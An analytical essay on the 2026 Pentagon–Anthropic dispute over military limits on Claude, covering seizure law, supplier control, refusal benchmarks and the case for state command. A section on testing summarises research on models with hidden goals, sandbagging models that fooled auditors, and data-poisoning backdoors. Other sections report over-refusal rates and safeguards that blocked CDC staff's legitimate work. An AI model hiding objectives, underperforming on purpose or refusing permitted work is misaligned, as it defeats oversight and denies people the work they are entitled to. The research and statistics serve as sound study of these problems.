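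Some seizure powers survive in other laws. The Military Selective Service Act lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for military goods, and another law allows something similar when war is under way or imminent. But these laws were written for plants and mines. Frontier companies train many of their models in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so seizing Anthropic's offices would not give the government control of those data centres.

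The comparison with wartime seizures is weakest on the labour the government needs after it takes control. Most seizures in the Second World War grew out of labour disputes, and workers often welcomed them. When Truman later seized the steel mills, he told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government, and the mills kept making the same steel. At a frontier AI company, the staff themselves might object, and the government would need them to design each new model.

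### Apple and the FBI

In February 2016 a federal magistrate in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino two months earlier. The order would have required Apple to write a version of its software that let the FBI guess the passcode without the phone erasing itself. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to do their work.

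Apple refused, arguing that the act gave courts no such power and that forcing it to write code was compelled speech. Later that month a magistrate in Brooklyn rejected a similar request in a drug case. He found, in a passage Rozenshtein quotes, that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The California court never ruled on Apple's objections, because the FBI paid an outside firm to open the phone and withdrew its request in March.

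The case is only partly comparable to forced retraining. In both, the state wants engineers to remove a protection that their employer added on purpose. The government's legal position would be stronger under the DPA, because that act expressly lets the president compel companies, while the All Writs Act only fills gaps in the courts' other powers. Its practical position would be worse. Apple estimated that the software would take six to ten people two to four weeks, and the FBI needed it to work on one phone. An AI supplier would have to repeat its work for each new model, and the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their release. The government also could not expect an outside firm to solve the problem, except perhaps a rival supplier.

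### Proposals for state control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of the leading AI work by 2027 or 2028, and argued that it should. He thought that private companies could not protect their model weights from Chinese spies, and that a technology he expected to decide wars should be under the chain of command. He expected the companies to more or less agree to a joint programme, working for the government much as Lockheed Martin does, rather than be taken over by force.

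Later in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI as capable as humans across most tasks. It also recommended long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Defense Production Act's top priority rating, DX, for the equipment they needed. The companies would stay privately owned but work under state direction, and the government already has the power to prioritise the equipment orders.

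One objection to a government project is that it might start the conflict it was meant to win. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would see such a project as a bid for dominance and might sabotage it. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), worried more about the concentration of power at home. If the state merged the leading developers into one project, whoever controlled it would have no domestic competitor, and outsiders would have no comparable model to check its work against. Aschenbrenner would reply that private control also concentrates power, in executives nobody elected. That is a fair point about today's companies, but several competing companies are still easier to hold in check than a single project run by those who also command the army.

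Nationalisation would almost certainly need an act of Congress and an enormous amount of money. Partial ownership is easier. In 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, a rare earths company, and the government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. A similar stake in an AI supplier might give the government influence over the company's usage policy without an order. The House bill to renew the DPA would set rules for using DPA funds to buy shares.

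Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government can avoid taking anything from a company by running an open model, because it then "commands the capability on its own terms". He claims that open models have caught up with the best commercial ones, which is too strong. He also notes that the leading open reasoning models come mostly from China, so the Pentagon would have to either trust models trained in a rival country or wait for American companies to release better open ones. His argument is still persuasive for tasks where a slightly older model is good enough, and for those tasks the government has little reason to compel a company.

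### The people who do the work

The government cannot easily use these powers over companies to compel their employees. The DPA's power over contracts excludes "contracts of employment", so the president can order Anthropic to deliver a model but cannot use the act to order a particular researcher to keep working there. The Thirteenth Amendment, which bans involuntary servitude, would be an obstacle to most other attempts to force researchers to stay. California, where several leading developers are based, also refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

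A military draft is an exception, since courts have long held that the amendment allows it. The government has a standby plan to draft doctors and nurses by profession. Congress could in theory do the same with machine learning researchers, but forcing them to turn up might not make them do good work. Training a frontier model depends on judgement about data, experiments and what to try next, and much of that knowledge is not written down. A court can count the shells a factory delivers, but it would have great difficulty deciding whether a retrained model was worse than it should be because the task was hard or because the researchers had stopped trying.

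In March 2016, Apple engineers told The New York Times that they might resign or refuse to write the software the FBI wanted. Such threats can be effective. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees said they would leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, and he was back within five days. But they had jobs waiting and a lot of money at stake, and they were defending their chief executive rather than a principle about weapons. At Google in 2018, thousands of employees signed the letter against Project Maven, but only a small number resigned. If a government compelled a company to supply AI, fewer employees might therefore leave than such letters suggest. The effect would depend on who left, because a few dozen researchers can be responsible for much of what makes one company's model better than another's.

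## What control does a supplier keep once its model is delivered?

A supplier that hands over a copy of its model for a classified network has almost no control over that copy afterwards, though it still decides how the next version will behave. If it instead keeps the model on its own computers and lets the military connect, it can also watch what users do and cut them off. The Pentagon's first case against Anthropic in 2026 described a delivered copy as if it were a connected service, and government lawyers later had to drop that part of the case.

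### A copy on a government network

Most public technical information about Claude Gov comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He stated that a deployed model does not change or get worse on its own, and that Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down.

Ramasamy has an interest in making his company look harmless. But the government never rebutted him, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that government lawyers relied on his description of the testing in their argument. The Pentagon said it was auditing its existing Anthropic software for tampering, and by August it had not said it found any.

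Emil Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude in combat and that the model could "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Both fears would be reasonable about an online service that its owner updates every week, but new data can affect Claude Gov only if Anthropic trains a replacement and the Pentagon installs it.

Anthropic can enforce its usage policy there only through the contract, so an analyst could ask Claude Gov to compile files on American protesters. The model might refuse because of its training, but if it complied, Anthropic would probably never find out unless someone told the company.

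### A service on the supplier's cloud

When the model runs on the supplier's own cloud, each request passes through computers that the supplier controls. The supplier can filter requests, change the model or close the account. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some storage and AI services after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it had based the decision on its own business records and had not looked at the unit's data. A supplier may therefore have agreed not to look at data that it is technically able to see.

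| What the supplier can do | Copy on a government network (Claude Gov) | Service on the supplier's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Read users' prompts | No | Yes, unless the contract or encryption prevents it |
| Block a request as it arrives | No | Yes |
| Change the model in use | No, it has to deliver a new one | Yes, unless the contract fixes the version |
| Switch the model off | No | Yes |
| Shape behaviour through training | Yes | Yes |
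| Decide what the next version is like | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's arrangement for classified work is closer to the right-hand column, because OpenAI runs the safeguards itself. OpenAI accepted the clause that Anthropic refused, but it kept more technical control than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov. NSPM-11 has since directed agencies to eliminate that kind of control. If the Pentagon had worried only about an interruption during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have troubled it more than Anthropic's.

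### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control

Training affects the model's behaviour wherever the model runs, sometimes in ways the supplier did not intend. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited the refusals that staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) encountered in 2025 when using the commercial version of Claude.

In its ruling, the court did not say what the staff had asked, or whether the refusals came from training or from a separate safeguard. A plausible explanation is the filters that Anthropic added to its new Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to stop people getting help with biological weapons. Some ordinary questions from a disease agency would closely resemble those the filters were built to catch.

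A message between Michael and Amodei described the problem as "almost resolved". The court saw no sign that the CDC suspected malice or carelessness, or was unhappy with the solution.

The episode is weak evidence of a threat to military operations, because the Pentagon's version had fewer restrictions and was tested separately. But it shows that a supplier's protections can unintentionally obstruct legitimate government work. Fixing the problem also required the supplier's help. A public health agency can usually wait for that help, but a military headquarters may not be able to in the first hours of a war.

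### How often models refuse military questions

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) measures how common such refusals are, using 221 questions written by US Army veterans. The main writer had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. Each question had to be realistic, common among soldiers and likely to be one that a model would treat as unsafe. The researchers put the questions to 31 public models and three military ones, and used another model to sort the replies into categories such as answers, refusals and evasions. They then repeated the test with 1,500 variations that other models had written.

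| Model | Refused, veterans' questions | Refused, machine-written variations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8% | 8.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 33.5% | 25.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 45.1% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.3% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.2% | 80.5% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 98.2% | 83.5% |

These rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions that models were likely to refuse. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and benefits if public ones look unsuitable. They did not test Claude Gov, and newer models have since replaced most of those on the list.

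Anthropic would not sign the Pentagon's clause and OpenAI did, yet Anthropic's models answered far more of the veterans' questions than OpenAI's. A supplier's contract is evidently a poor guide to what its model will do. Suppliers also do not seem to control refusals very precisely. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6 per cent of the questions when it answered directly and 83.3 per cent when it reasoned first.

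Claude 4.5 Sonnet also gave no response to 12.8 per cent of the questions. FitzGerald and colleagues think separate safeguards caused these blank responses. If so, the blanks would not occur on Claude Gov, because its only remaining monitor cannot intervene.

A different test found hardly any refusals. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested a range of models on more than 500 questions about the rules that bind soldiers and marked the answers for accuracy. Claude 4.5 Haiku refused six questions, or 1.1 per cent, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Next 80B refused nine. The few refusals tended to concern serious matters, such as when troops may open fire and how they must treat detainees.

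The actual refusal rate for a working analyst depends on what the analyst asks, and neither test sampled real military traffic. A logistics officer might go a year without a refusal, while someone who studies bomb-making to protect convoys could get one every day. The tests also don't measure how much a refusal disrupts the user's work. Often the user can switch to another model or ask a colleague, and loses only a few minutes.

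### How models behave in simulated crises

Training also affects how forceful a model's advice is. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at CSIS, a Washington think tank, gave seven models 400 foreign policy scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The models also often recommended milder action to China or Russia than to the United States or Britain.

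For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games against one another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, though all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model gave in to its opponent. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but much more aggressive when it had a deadline.

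These results are poor forecasts of a real crisis. Payne's models had sole command of a country, and their mistakes had no real consequences. He also had no human players for comparison, so the design of the game may have caused some of the escalation. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared 214 national security experts with models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions, some models more than others.

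The experiments are better evidence about what happens when an armed force changes models. Two models given the same reports can recommend different responses. Nobody has written that difference into a contract, and the supplier may not know about it. An officer who has learned over a year that one model tends to be cautious would have to learn how its replacement tends to respond, possibly during a crisis.

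### What testing can find

The government's remaining technical worries were hidden behaviour and future versions. In his memo, Michael warned of "hidden biases or backdoors". A backdoor is a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input triggers it. Axios reported that, at the May hearing, Judge Katsas suggested the court could "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time", because the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic.

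Katsas had a point even about a model that never changes, because in war people will ask it many kinds of questions it was never tested on.

Anthropic pointed to the tests that each new version must pass before anyone uses it in operations. This is a convincing answer for ordinary refusals. If Anthropic trained a future Claude to refuse targeting work, testers could find out by asking it to do some, and the Pentagon could keep the old version. The government did not explain to the California court why its tests would miss such a change.

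Testing is much less reliable against behaviour that somebody has hidden on purpose. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. The Pentagon's tests, as the court described them, also work by sending the model prompts.

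One team's failure is weak evidence, but a larger exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute had a similar result. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues built five models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability in certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. Studying only the models' answers failed because the deceptive models imitated weaker models too well.

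Outsiders could also sabotage a model by tampering with its training data. Alexandra Souly and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, which made the model produce gibberish when it read a trigger phrase. The number was about the same for a small model and for one more than twenty times larger. Their largest model was still far smaller than a frontier model, and making a model produce gibberish is easier than planting a subtle bias in targeting. But a foreign intelligence service could try this against any company that trains on text from the internet, including one that has agreed to all the Pentagon's terms.

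Testing is therefore a good way to check whether Anthropic has built its public objections into the next Claude, but a poor way to detect secret sabotage. The Pentagon could check more reliably if its testers could study the weights and some of the training data as well as the model's replies. Suppliers would have to cooperate more, since the training data is among their most closely guarded secrets.

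### Making a supplier easier to replace

If the Pentagon could replace any supplier quickly, what each one trained into its model would matter less. Wei and Shu's test is whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. In the state-owned system they favour, a layer of software sits between the models and the people who act on their output. It assigns each task to a model, converts every model's output into a standard format, keeps the logs and blocks any serious action until an authorised person approves it. Allies could use different models and still work together, as long as they agreed on the format and the rules.

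The state has to build and maintain that layer, which is a large software project. A standard format also tends to hide whatever one model does unusually well. And engineers adjust their instructions to a particular model's quirks, so replacing the model means revising the instructions and repeating the tests, even if connecting the new one takes only an afternoon.

An agency can stay on a version it has tested ("pinning") and go back to it if a newer one disappoints ("rollback"). A copy like Claude Gov is pinned by default. On a supplier's cloud, the agency needs a contract term that keeps the old version available, because suppliers routinely retire old models. Anthropic promises its commercial customers at least 60 days' notice, which is probably too short for a military system that needs fresh approval. An agency that stays on an old model also keeps that model's flaws and misses the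 improvements in the new one. During a long war, it might have to choose between a model it trusts and a much better one that it has barely tested.

If the government holds its own copy of a model, the supplier can no longer shut it off. The government then has to provide secure computers, protect the weights from theft, and have its own staff watch for misuse, since the supplier cannot. It also needs the legal right to keep using the copy. If the licence ends with the contract, the government could have a working model on its own computers that it may not lawfully use. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* recounts that in August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI, and that the quarrel with Anthropic soon exposed conflicts in that strategy.

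An agency with several suppliers can send a refused request to another model, but it has to pay for and test each one. Vetting a new supplier can also take a long time; Anthropic's took 18 months. And a second model helps only if it will answer what the first refuses. Judging by the veterans' test, an analyst refused by Claude 4.5 Opus would have had a worse chance of getting an answer from GPT-5.2.

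Grogan favours open-weight models because no supplier can withdraw them, but they come with the supplier's training, including any training to refuse requests. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refused 97 per cent of the veterans' questions. EdgeRunner trained it further to make a military model, which still refused 96.7 per cent.

An open model can also carry political bias that is hard to notice. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that China's DeepSeek R1 ordinarily wrote code with serious security flaws 19 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 27 per cent when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably an unintended effect of training. A customer who tested the model only on neutral requests would have missed it.

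All of these designs assume that another model is available. Wei and Shu add that a system needs a planned way to keep working without one, because a system that stops may be safe but is still brittle. In practice, officers would need to be able to read the reports and build a target list by hand. They would have to practise regularly, which would use some of the staff time the model was supposed to save.

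## What is the case for leaving wartime decisions to the state alone?

If the Pentagon had several interchangeable models, it could work around any one supplier's limits. Many of its defenders think it should not have to, because a company has no right to set such limits at all. Pentagon officials take this position, as do the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), some defence technology executives, and several independent writers.

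People who would leave wartime decisions to the state alone differ on what it may do when a company sets limits on its model. Some claim only that the state may refuse to buy the model, while others claim that it may punish the company or force it to drop the limits. The right to refuse is much easier to defend, and most of their arguments establish only that right.

### Voters cannot remove a company's board

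In a democracy, the people who decide how the military uses force should answer to voters. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but not Dario Amodei or Anthropic's board. If limiting what the military may do with a tool is a decision about the use of force, Amodei should not make it. The technology analyst Ben Thompson makes a similar argument in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, asking what should decide which uses are allowed if not laws passed by an elected Congress.

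Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, strengthens the argument by pointing out that somebody has to interpret the words in any limit on military use. A supplier that does so is making military policy. Even a ban on targeting innocent civilians, which sounds uncontroversial, requires somebody to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. An exception for "defensive" autonomous weapons raises the same problem. Luckey asks whether it would cover protecting a ship during an attack, or a carrier group off the coast of a country that regards its presence as offensive.

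Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, replies to Luckey that democracy requires the public to choose its leaders and those leaders to decide on national security, but does not require private citizens to supply whatever the government wants on the government's terms. Wiblin, a podcast host who has long campaigned for AI regulation, also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which people who wanted AI companies to be able to limit the military's use of their products outnumbered those who would leave the decision to the military by nearly two to one. The poll shows that Anthropic's position was popular, but popularity does not make a company accountable, and Luckey could fairly answer that elections exist to settle such questions.

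A better reply is that an elected government had accepted the limits. In The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy for the Trump administration, recounts that the administration expanded Anthropic's contract in summer 2025 and kept both restrictions. A contract term binds the Pentagon only because an official who answers to the president agreed to it. The Pentagon's defenders can rightly say that a later official may judge differently, as Emil Michael did after taking over the department's AI work that August. But in that case accountable officials disagreed with one another, and nobody had taken the decision away from them.

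*Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) reports a broader claim by Luckey, that a defence company which is more selective about its customers than the law requires wants a "corporatocracy". He thinks Google's departure from Project Maven in 2018 pointed to a world where executives had more power over foreign policy than the president. The outcome does not support him, because Google decided only its own involvement. Palantir took over the work, and the Pentagon's policy did not change.

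Some supporters of Anthropic's restrictions accept the narrower argument about accountability. An essay in Tech Policy Press agrees with the company's red lines but holds that "the people and their elected representatives" must draw them. *Anthropic's line in the sand*, from IHRB, a human rights institute that wants the company to stand firm, grants that strategic decisions about war belong to legitimate governments. Both positions are compatible with a company declining to sell, but they are harder to reconcile with a company hoping its contract terms will substitute for legislation.

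### Commanders need to know that a tool will work

Before an operation, a commander has to know what each tool will do. A supplier's limits can leave the commander unsure, and in combat there may be no time to resolve the doubt. The military should therefore not depend on tools with such limits. The Pentagon framed this as a question of authority in March, saying it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", as O'Brien and Toropin (2026) report in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*.

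Michael described two scenarios that worried him on the *All-In* podcast. In the first, a Chinese hypersonic missile might leave the United States 90 seconds to respond, too little time for a human operator to make out the target by eye. In the second, a swarm of drones might attack a base full of sleeping soldiers, where a laser could shoot them down without waiting for a human. According to an Associated Press story in The Republic, he said that Anthropic offered him an exception for each case. He replied that exceptions don't work, because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years.

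That is a good reason to prefer a general permission to a list of exceptions. The scenarios are less convincing, because a chatbot is an unlikely choice for either job. Navies have used automatic guns against incoming missiles since the 1980s, and those guns run on fast, specialised software. But Michael was partly talking about the future, and wanted a partner for autonomous systems that would not "wig out in the middle".

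AFPI turned the worry into a legal argument in a brief filed with the D.C. Circuit in April. *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026) summarises the position that operational control "can't rest with a private permission structure" and that warfighting decisions must stay with officials accountable under the Constitution. Thayer adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. This is plausible, since an engineer who plans a bridge around one steel mill has a problem if the mill closes, whatever the owner's motives.

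But a limit fixed in advance is not a veto over operations. If planners have known about it for a year, it is closer to a missile's range, which also rules out some plans but is not regarded by anyone as interference by the manufacturer. Amodei drew this distinction when he said his exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

Luckey's point about language weakens the comparison, since people argue about what "autonomous" means in a way they don't about a missile's range. A commander might discover mid-operation that nobody had settled whether a use was allowed. The outcome would then depend on who controls the software. With a copy like Claude Gov, the commander would decide, and any argument with Anthropic would come later. Wiblin notes that the contract also gave Anthropic no right to cut the military off suddenly. The closest thing to a veto was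 the requirement, as Michael described it, that he request exceptions by phone. A contract could avoid that by letting the Pentagon grant itself an exception in an emergency and report it afterwards.

Several suppliers with different limits would be harder to manage than one. In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), Luckey warns of a "patchwork" in which planners have to check each operation against five companies' rules. NATO had a similar problem in Afghanistan, where many member states restricted what their troops could do or where they could go. Commanders constantly complained about these "caveats" and had to plan around them. A patchwork of company rules would be as much of a nuisance, and it would have less authority because the caveats at least came from elected governments.

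Luckey undercut his own argument when he told Axios that somebody could probably have obtained "something equivalent to those policies" by raising them more tactfully. If so, the Pentagon could tolerate the limits and was really objecting to Anthropic's manner. The Pentagon also kept using Claude within the company's terms during the Iran war, and Michael said it would extend the six-month deadline for sensitive operations if necessary. Commanders evidently managed with the limits in this war, though that does not prove the limits would be harmless in a bigger one.

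The Pentagon's need for reliable tools is still probably its best reason to choose another supplier. Even Wiblin says it could be a reasonable ground for ending the contract.

### Starlink in Ukraine

The most worrying example of a private owner affecting a military operation comes from Ukraine. In February 2022, as Russia invaded, Elon Musk's company SpaceX switched on its satellite internet service, Starlink, to replace networks that Russia had damaged. Ukrainian forces had no comparable alternative and were soon using it to fly drones, direct artillery and keep in touch with headquarters.

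Two incidents from September 2022 are often confused. In the first, Ukraine planned to attack Russian warships at Sevastopol, in Crimea, with explosive sea drones. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near the coast, but Isaacson later withdrew this account. The Washington Post's correction, reprinted by The Daily Wire, states that Musk had already disabled coverage within 100 km of the coast and refused a Ukrainian request to activate it. Musk said, according to DW, that the regions "were not activated" and that SpaceX had deactivated nothing. He said he had feared making his company complicit in a major act of war. American sanctions on Crimea were also an obstacle to providing service there, and Musk later said he would have obeyed a presidential order to turn it on.

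The other incident, near Kherson, is more serious and more disputed. The Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025) carries a Reuters investigation in which three people familiar with the order said that Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas Ukraine was trying to retake, and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said that troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav as a result. Ukraine later recaptured Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

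SpaceX called the reporting "inaccurate" without specifying any error. A few months earlier, Musk had written, "We would never do such a thing". Reuters could not establish why Musk gave the order, exactly when he gave it, or how long the outage lasted. Its sources believed he feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons, as did some senior American officials.

Nobody disputes that SpaceX has limited Ukraine's use of Starlink at other times. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, said in February 2023 that it had never meant the service for offensive purposes and had taken steps to prevent such use. For ten days in October 2026, Starlink stopped working for Ukrainian users on anything moving faster than 160 km/h. The limit disrupted several combat missions and kept Ukraine from using the network to intercept jet-powered Russian drones. It was reportedly meant to make Ukraine stop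 its long-range strikes on Russia's oil industry. In November, during peace talks, a speed limit also affected Ukraine's access to Starshield, SpaceX's version of Starlink for government customers. Because Starshield is a Pentagon service, that restriction may have reflected Washington's wishes as much as Musk's.

Starlink therefore supports the argument about command. Musk's judgment, perhaps a sensible one, affected what an army could do, and Ukraine's voters and generals had no say in it. But the danger came from features that Claude Gov lacks. SpaceX runs Starlink as a live service and can switch off a region from California, while Anthropic cannot access a copy of its model after delivering it. Musk's decisions in 2022 were also improvised. If SpaceX had specified in writing beforehand where the service would work and for what uses, Ukrainian planners would have known not to send sea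 drones outside the coverage area.

An "any lawful use" clause would not have helped Ukraine much, because permission to use a service doesn't guarantee that the provider will keep it running. A promise to keep it running might have helped. Lori Garver, a former deputy head of NASA, asked for "contractual assurances" of this sort after Musk threatened in 2025 to decommission the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, a threat he later withdrew. The United States did not label SpaceX a supply chain risk over Kherson or the spacecraft threat. The company had about $22 billion in federal contracts at the time of the Reuters report.

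### The law already forbids what is wrong

Michael made this argument most clearly in February. Congress passes laws, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and the military complies. A company that forbids something this process allows replaces the legislature's judgment with its own. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) quotes him as refusing to let any company dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". He pointed to a "robust set of laws about surveillance" and to years of Pentagon rules on autonomy.

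Michael said "We want guardrails," but ones "tuned for military applications". He had some reason to complain, since Anthropic's published policy for ordinary customers ruled out designing weapons and tracking people for "battlefield management applications", and an army can hardly work under such terms. But by then the company had agreed to drop everything except the two restrictions.

Michael's argument assumes that Congress has permitted whatever it has not forbidden. That is often right legally, but Congress may never have considered the matter. A company does not overrule anyone by declining to sell for a use that Congress never discussed. On autonomous weapons, Michael also relied largely on rules the Pentagon writes for itself. Hegseth could change those rules without a vote, so a limit in a contract might be the only one he could not remove alone.

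The argument is weakest where the executive interprets the law in secret. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls under a law that let the government obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. A secret court accepted that these records were relevant. Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the programme in June 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorised it. During the roughly seven years of secrecy, government lawyers would have told a supplier whose contract allowed "any lawful use" that the programme was lawful.

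Thompson concedes much of this. He writes that the agency can be "aggressive and creative" in interpreting surveillance law, and that one might have hoped phone companies would resist as Anthropic did. He also thinks that many protections depended on surveillance being tedious, and that AI removes the tedium. But he wants Congress to respond with new laws and stronger oversight, because he regards relying on an unelected executive as a step towards despotism.

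That is the right long-term answer, and courts and Congress did end the phone records programme. But they acted only after a leak, and a supplier's refusal could help in the meantime. It is unclear how much, because a supplier that cannot see what happens on a classified network would not know when to object. Whether existing surveillance law is adequate matters more to the case for supplier limits than to the Pentagon's right to choose its tools, because an official who thinks the law is sufficient may reasonably buy from a company that agrees.

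### Aircraft makers do not choose targets

Another argument is that AI companies should be treated like other military suppliers. Companies that build fighter jets and missiles have no say in what the military targets with them. If a frontier model is one more piece of military equipment, its supplier should have no say in how the military uses it.

The comparison is partly fair, but Anthropic did not ask to choose targets, and arms makers do influence what the military can do with their products by deciding what to develop and offer. Luckey himself told the Hoover Institution (2026) that Anduril uses its own money "to decide what products to build" and then sells them to the government. Manufacturers also state how fast an aircraft may fly and how much it can carry. Amodei's objection to autonomous warfare was largely a similar warning that the product was not reliable enough for the job.

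The Pentagon has a good argument by analogy with aircraft. An aircraft maker warns pilots of an aircraft's limits, but the air force may exceed them in an emergency and accept the risk. By the same reasoning, Anthropic should tell the Pentagon where Claude fails and leave the decision to commanders. The argument is weaker because commanders cannot judge the danger of using a model as well as they can with an aircraft. Engineers understand why a wing breaks and can test one until it does, but nobody can test a general-purpose model on every question people might ask it in a war.

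Luckey's remarks help Anthropic here. Asked about Henry Kissinger's fear of AI fighter planes, he said that a fighter can run on software that engineers can formally verify and that behaves the same way every time. He called such systems "radically different" from large language models. He is probably too confident about fighters, since consistent software can still mistake a fishing boat for a warship. But if he is right about the difference, decades of experience with missiles are a poor guide to Claude.

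The maker does not always know best. Anthropic knows how its model behaved in training and in its own tests, while the Pentagon knows the missions and runs its own tests on classified tasks. The company's expertise is also largely irrelevant to its other restriction. Claude may well be good at compiling files on Americans, but the main objection to letting it do so is moral and political. AI engineers have no special authority on such questions, though they have as much right as anyone to refuse the work.

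Michael worried that an AI model, unlike a missile, could subtly carry its maker's views into the work it is used for. In a comment quoted by Semafor, he said that he did not want Lockheed Martin designing weapons with a model that had a "policy bias" from Anthropic's constitution and culture, but that Boeing was welcome to use it for commercial jets. He gave no example of a biased design, but a buyer may be cautious about a risk that is hard to test for. His remark about Boeing also shows that the remedy could have been much narrower than the boycott Hegseth had ordered a week earlier.

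### China's army has no such limits

The remaining argument is that the United States may lose a war if it accepts limits that China does not have, and so it should not accept them. China is building autonomous weapons, which can make a force faster and larger, and no Chinese company can publicly refuse to help its army. Michael said that the military needs swarms of armed drones and underwater vehicles to compete. Luckey told the Hoover Institution that he wants a navy of a thousand ships or more, roughly three times the present number, and that there will never be enough sailors to crew it without automating most of the jobs.

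Even if all this is true, it doesn't show that Anthropic's limits would put the United States at a disadvantage. The ban on mass surveillance of Americans has almost no bearing on a war over Taiwan. The ban on autonomous warfare would matter only if the weapons needed a model like Claude and no other supplier would provide one. Amodei also accepted much of the premise. In the February statement that Thompson quotes, he wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and he had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

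The disagreement was partly about timing. Michael could say that an army learns by using new weapons, and that one that waits for perfect reliability will start too late. Amodei could reply that a weapon gives no advantage if it attacks the wrong target. Neither can settle this without evidence on how often such a system would fail, which is a question for testers and has little to do with loyalty.

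The argument from rivalry gives some support to compelling a company to supply the military. If only one company could build something the country needed to survive, few people would insist on its freedom to refuse. But the argument doesn't justify excluding Anthropic, because a country competing with rivals gains nothing by shutting out one of its best developers. Neil Chilson, a Republican former official who works on AI policy, made roughly this objection when he said the designation would hurt both the American AI industry and the military's access to the best technology.

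### From refusing to buy to punishing the seller

Almost everyone in the dispute accepts that the Pentagon could have ended the contract, and they disagree about what else it could do to the supplier. Wiblin accepts this, and Thompson suggests that replacing Claude with an alternative would be a fitting end to the stand-off. The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. That brief, *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Hwang, 2026), acknowledges that Congress gave the department "substantial power to mitigate supply-chain risks". The Tech Policy Press essay argues that a company should not set the limits, but it also calls the designation "a brazen abuse of power".

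Luckey wants the government to be able to do much more. He told Axios that he would have been "more forceful" than the Pentagon was, and according to Gizmodo he cited President Truman's takeover of the railroads as a precedent. Truman seized the railroads over labour disputes in 1946 and 1950, but he relied on statutes that Congress had passed for the purpose. The example supports compelling a company under a clear law, but not punishing it for the terms it offers.

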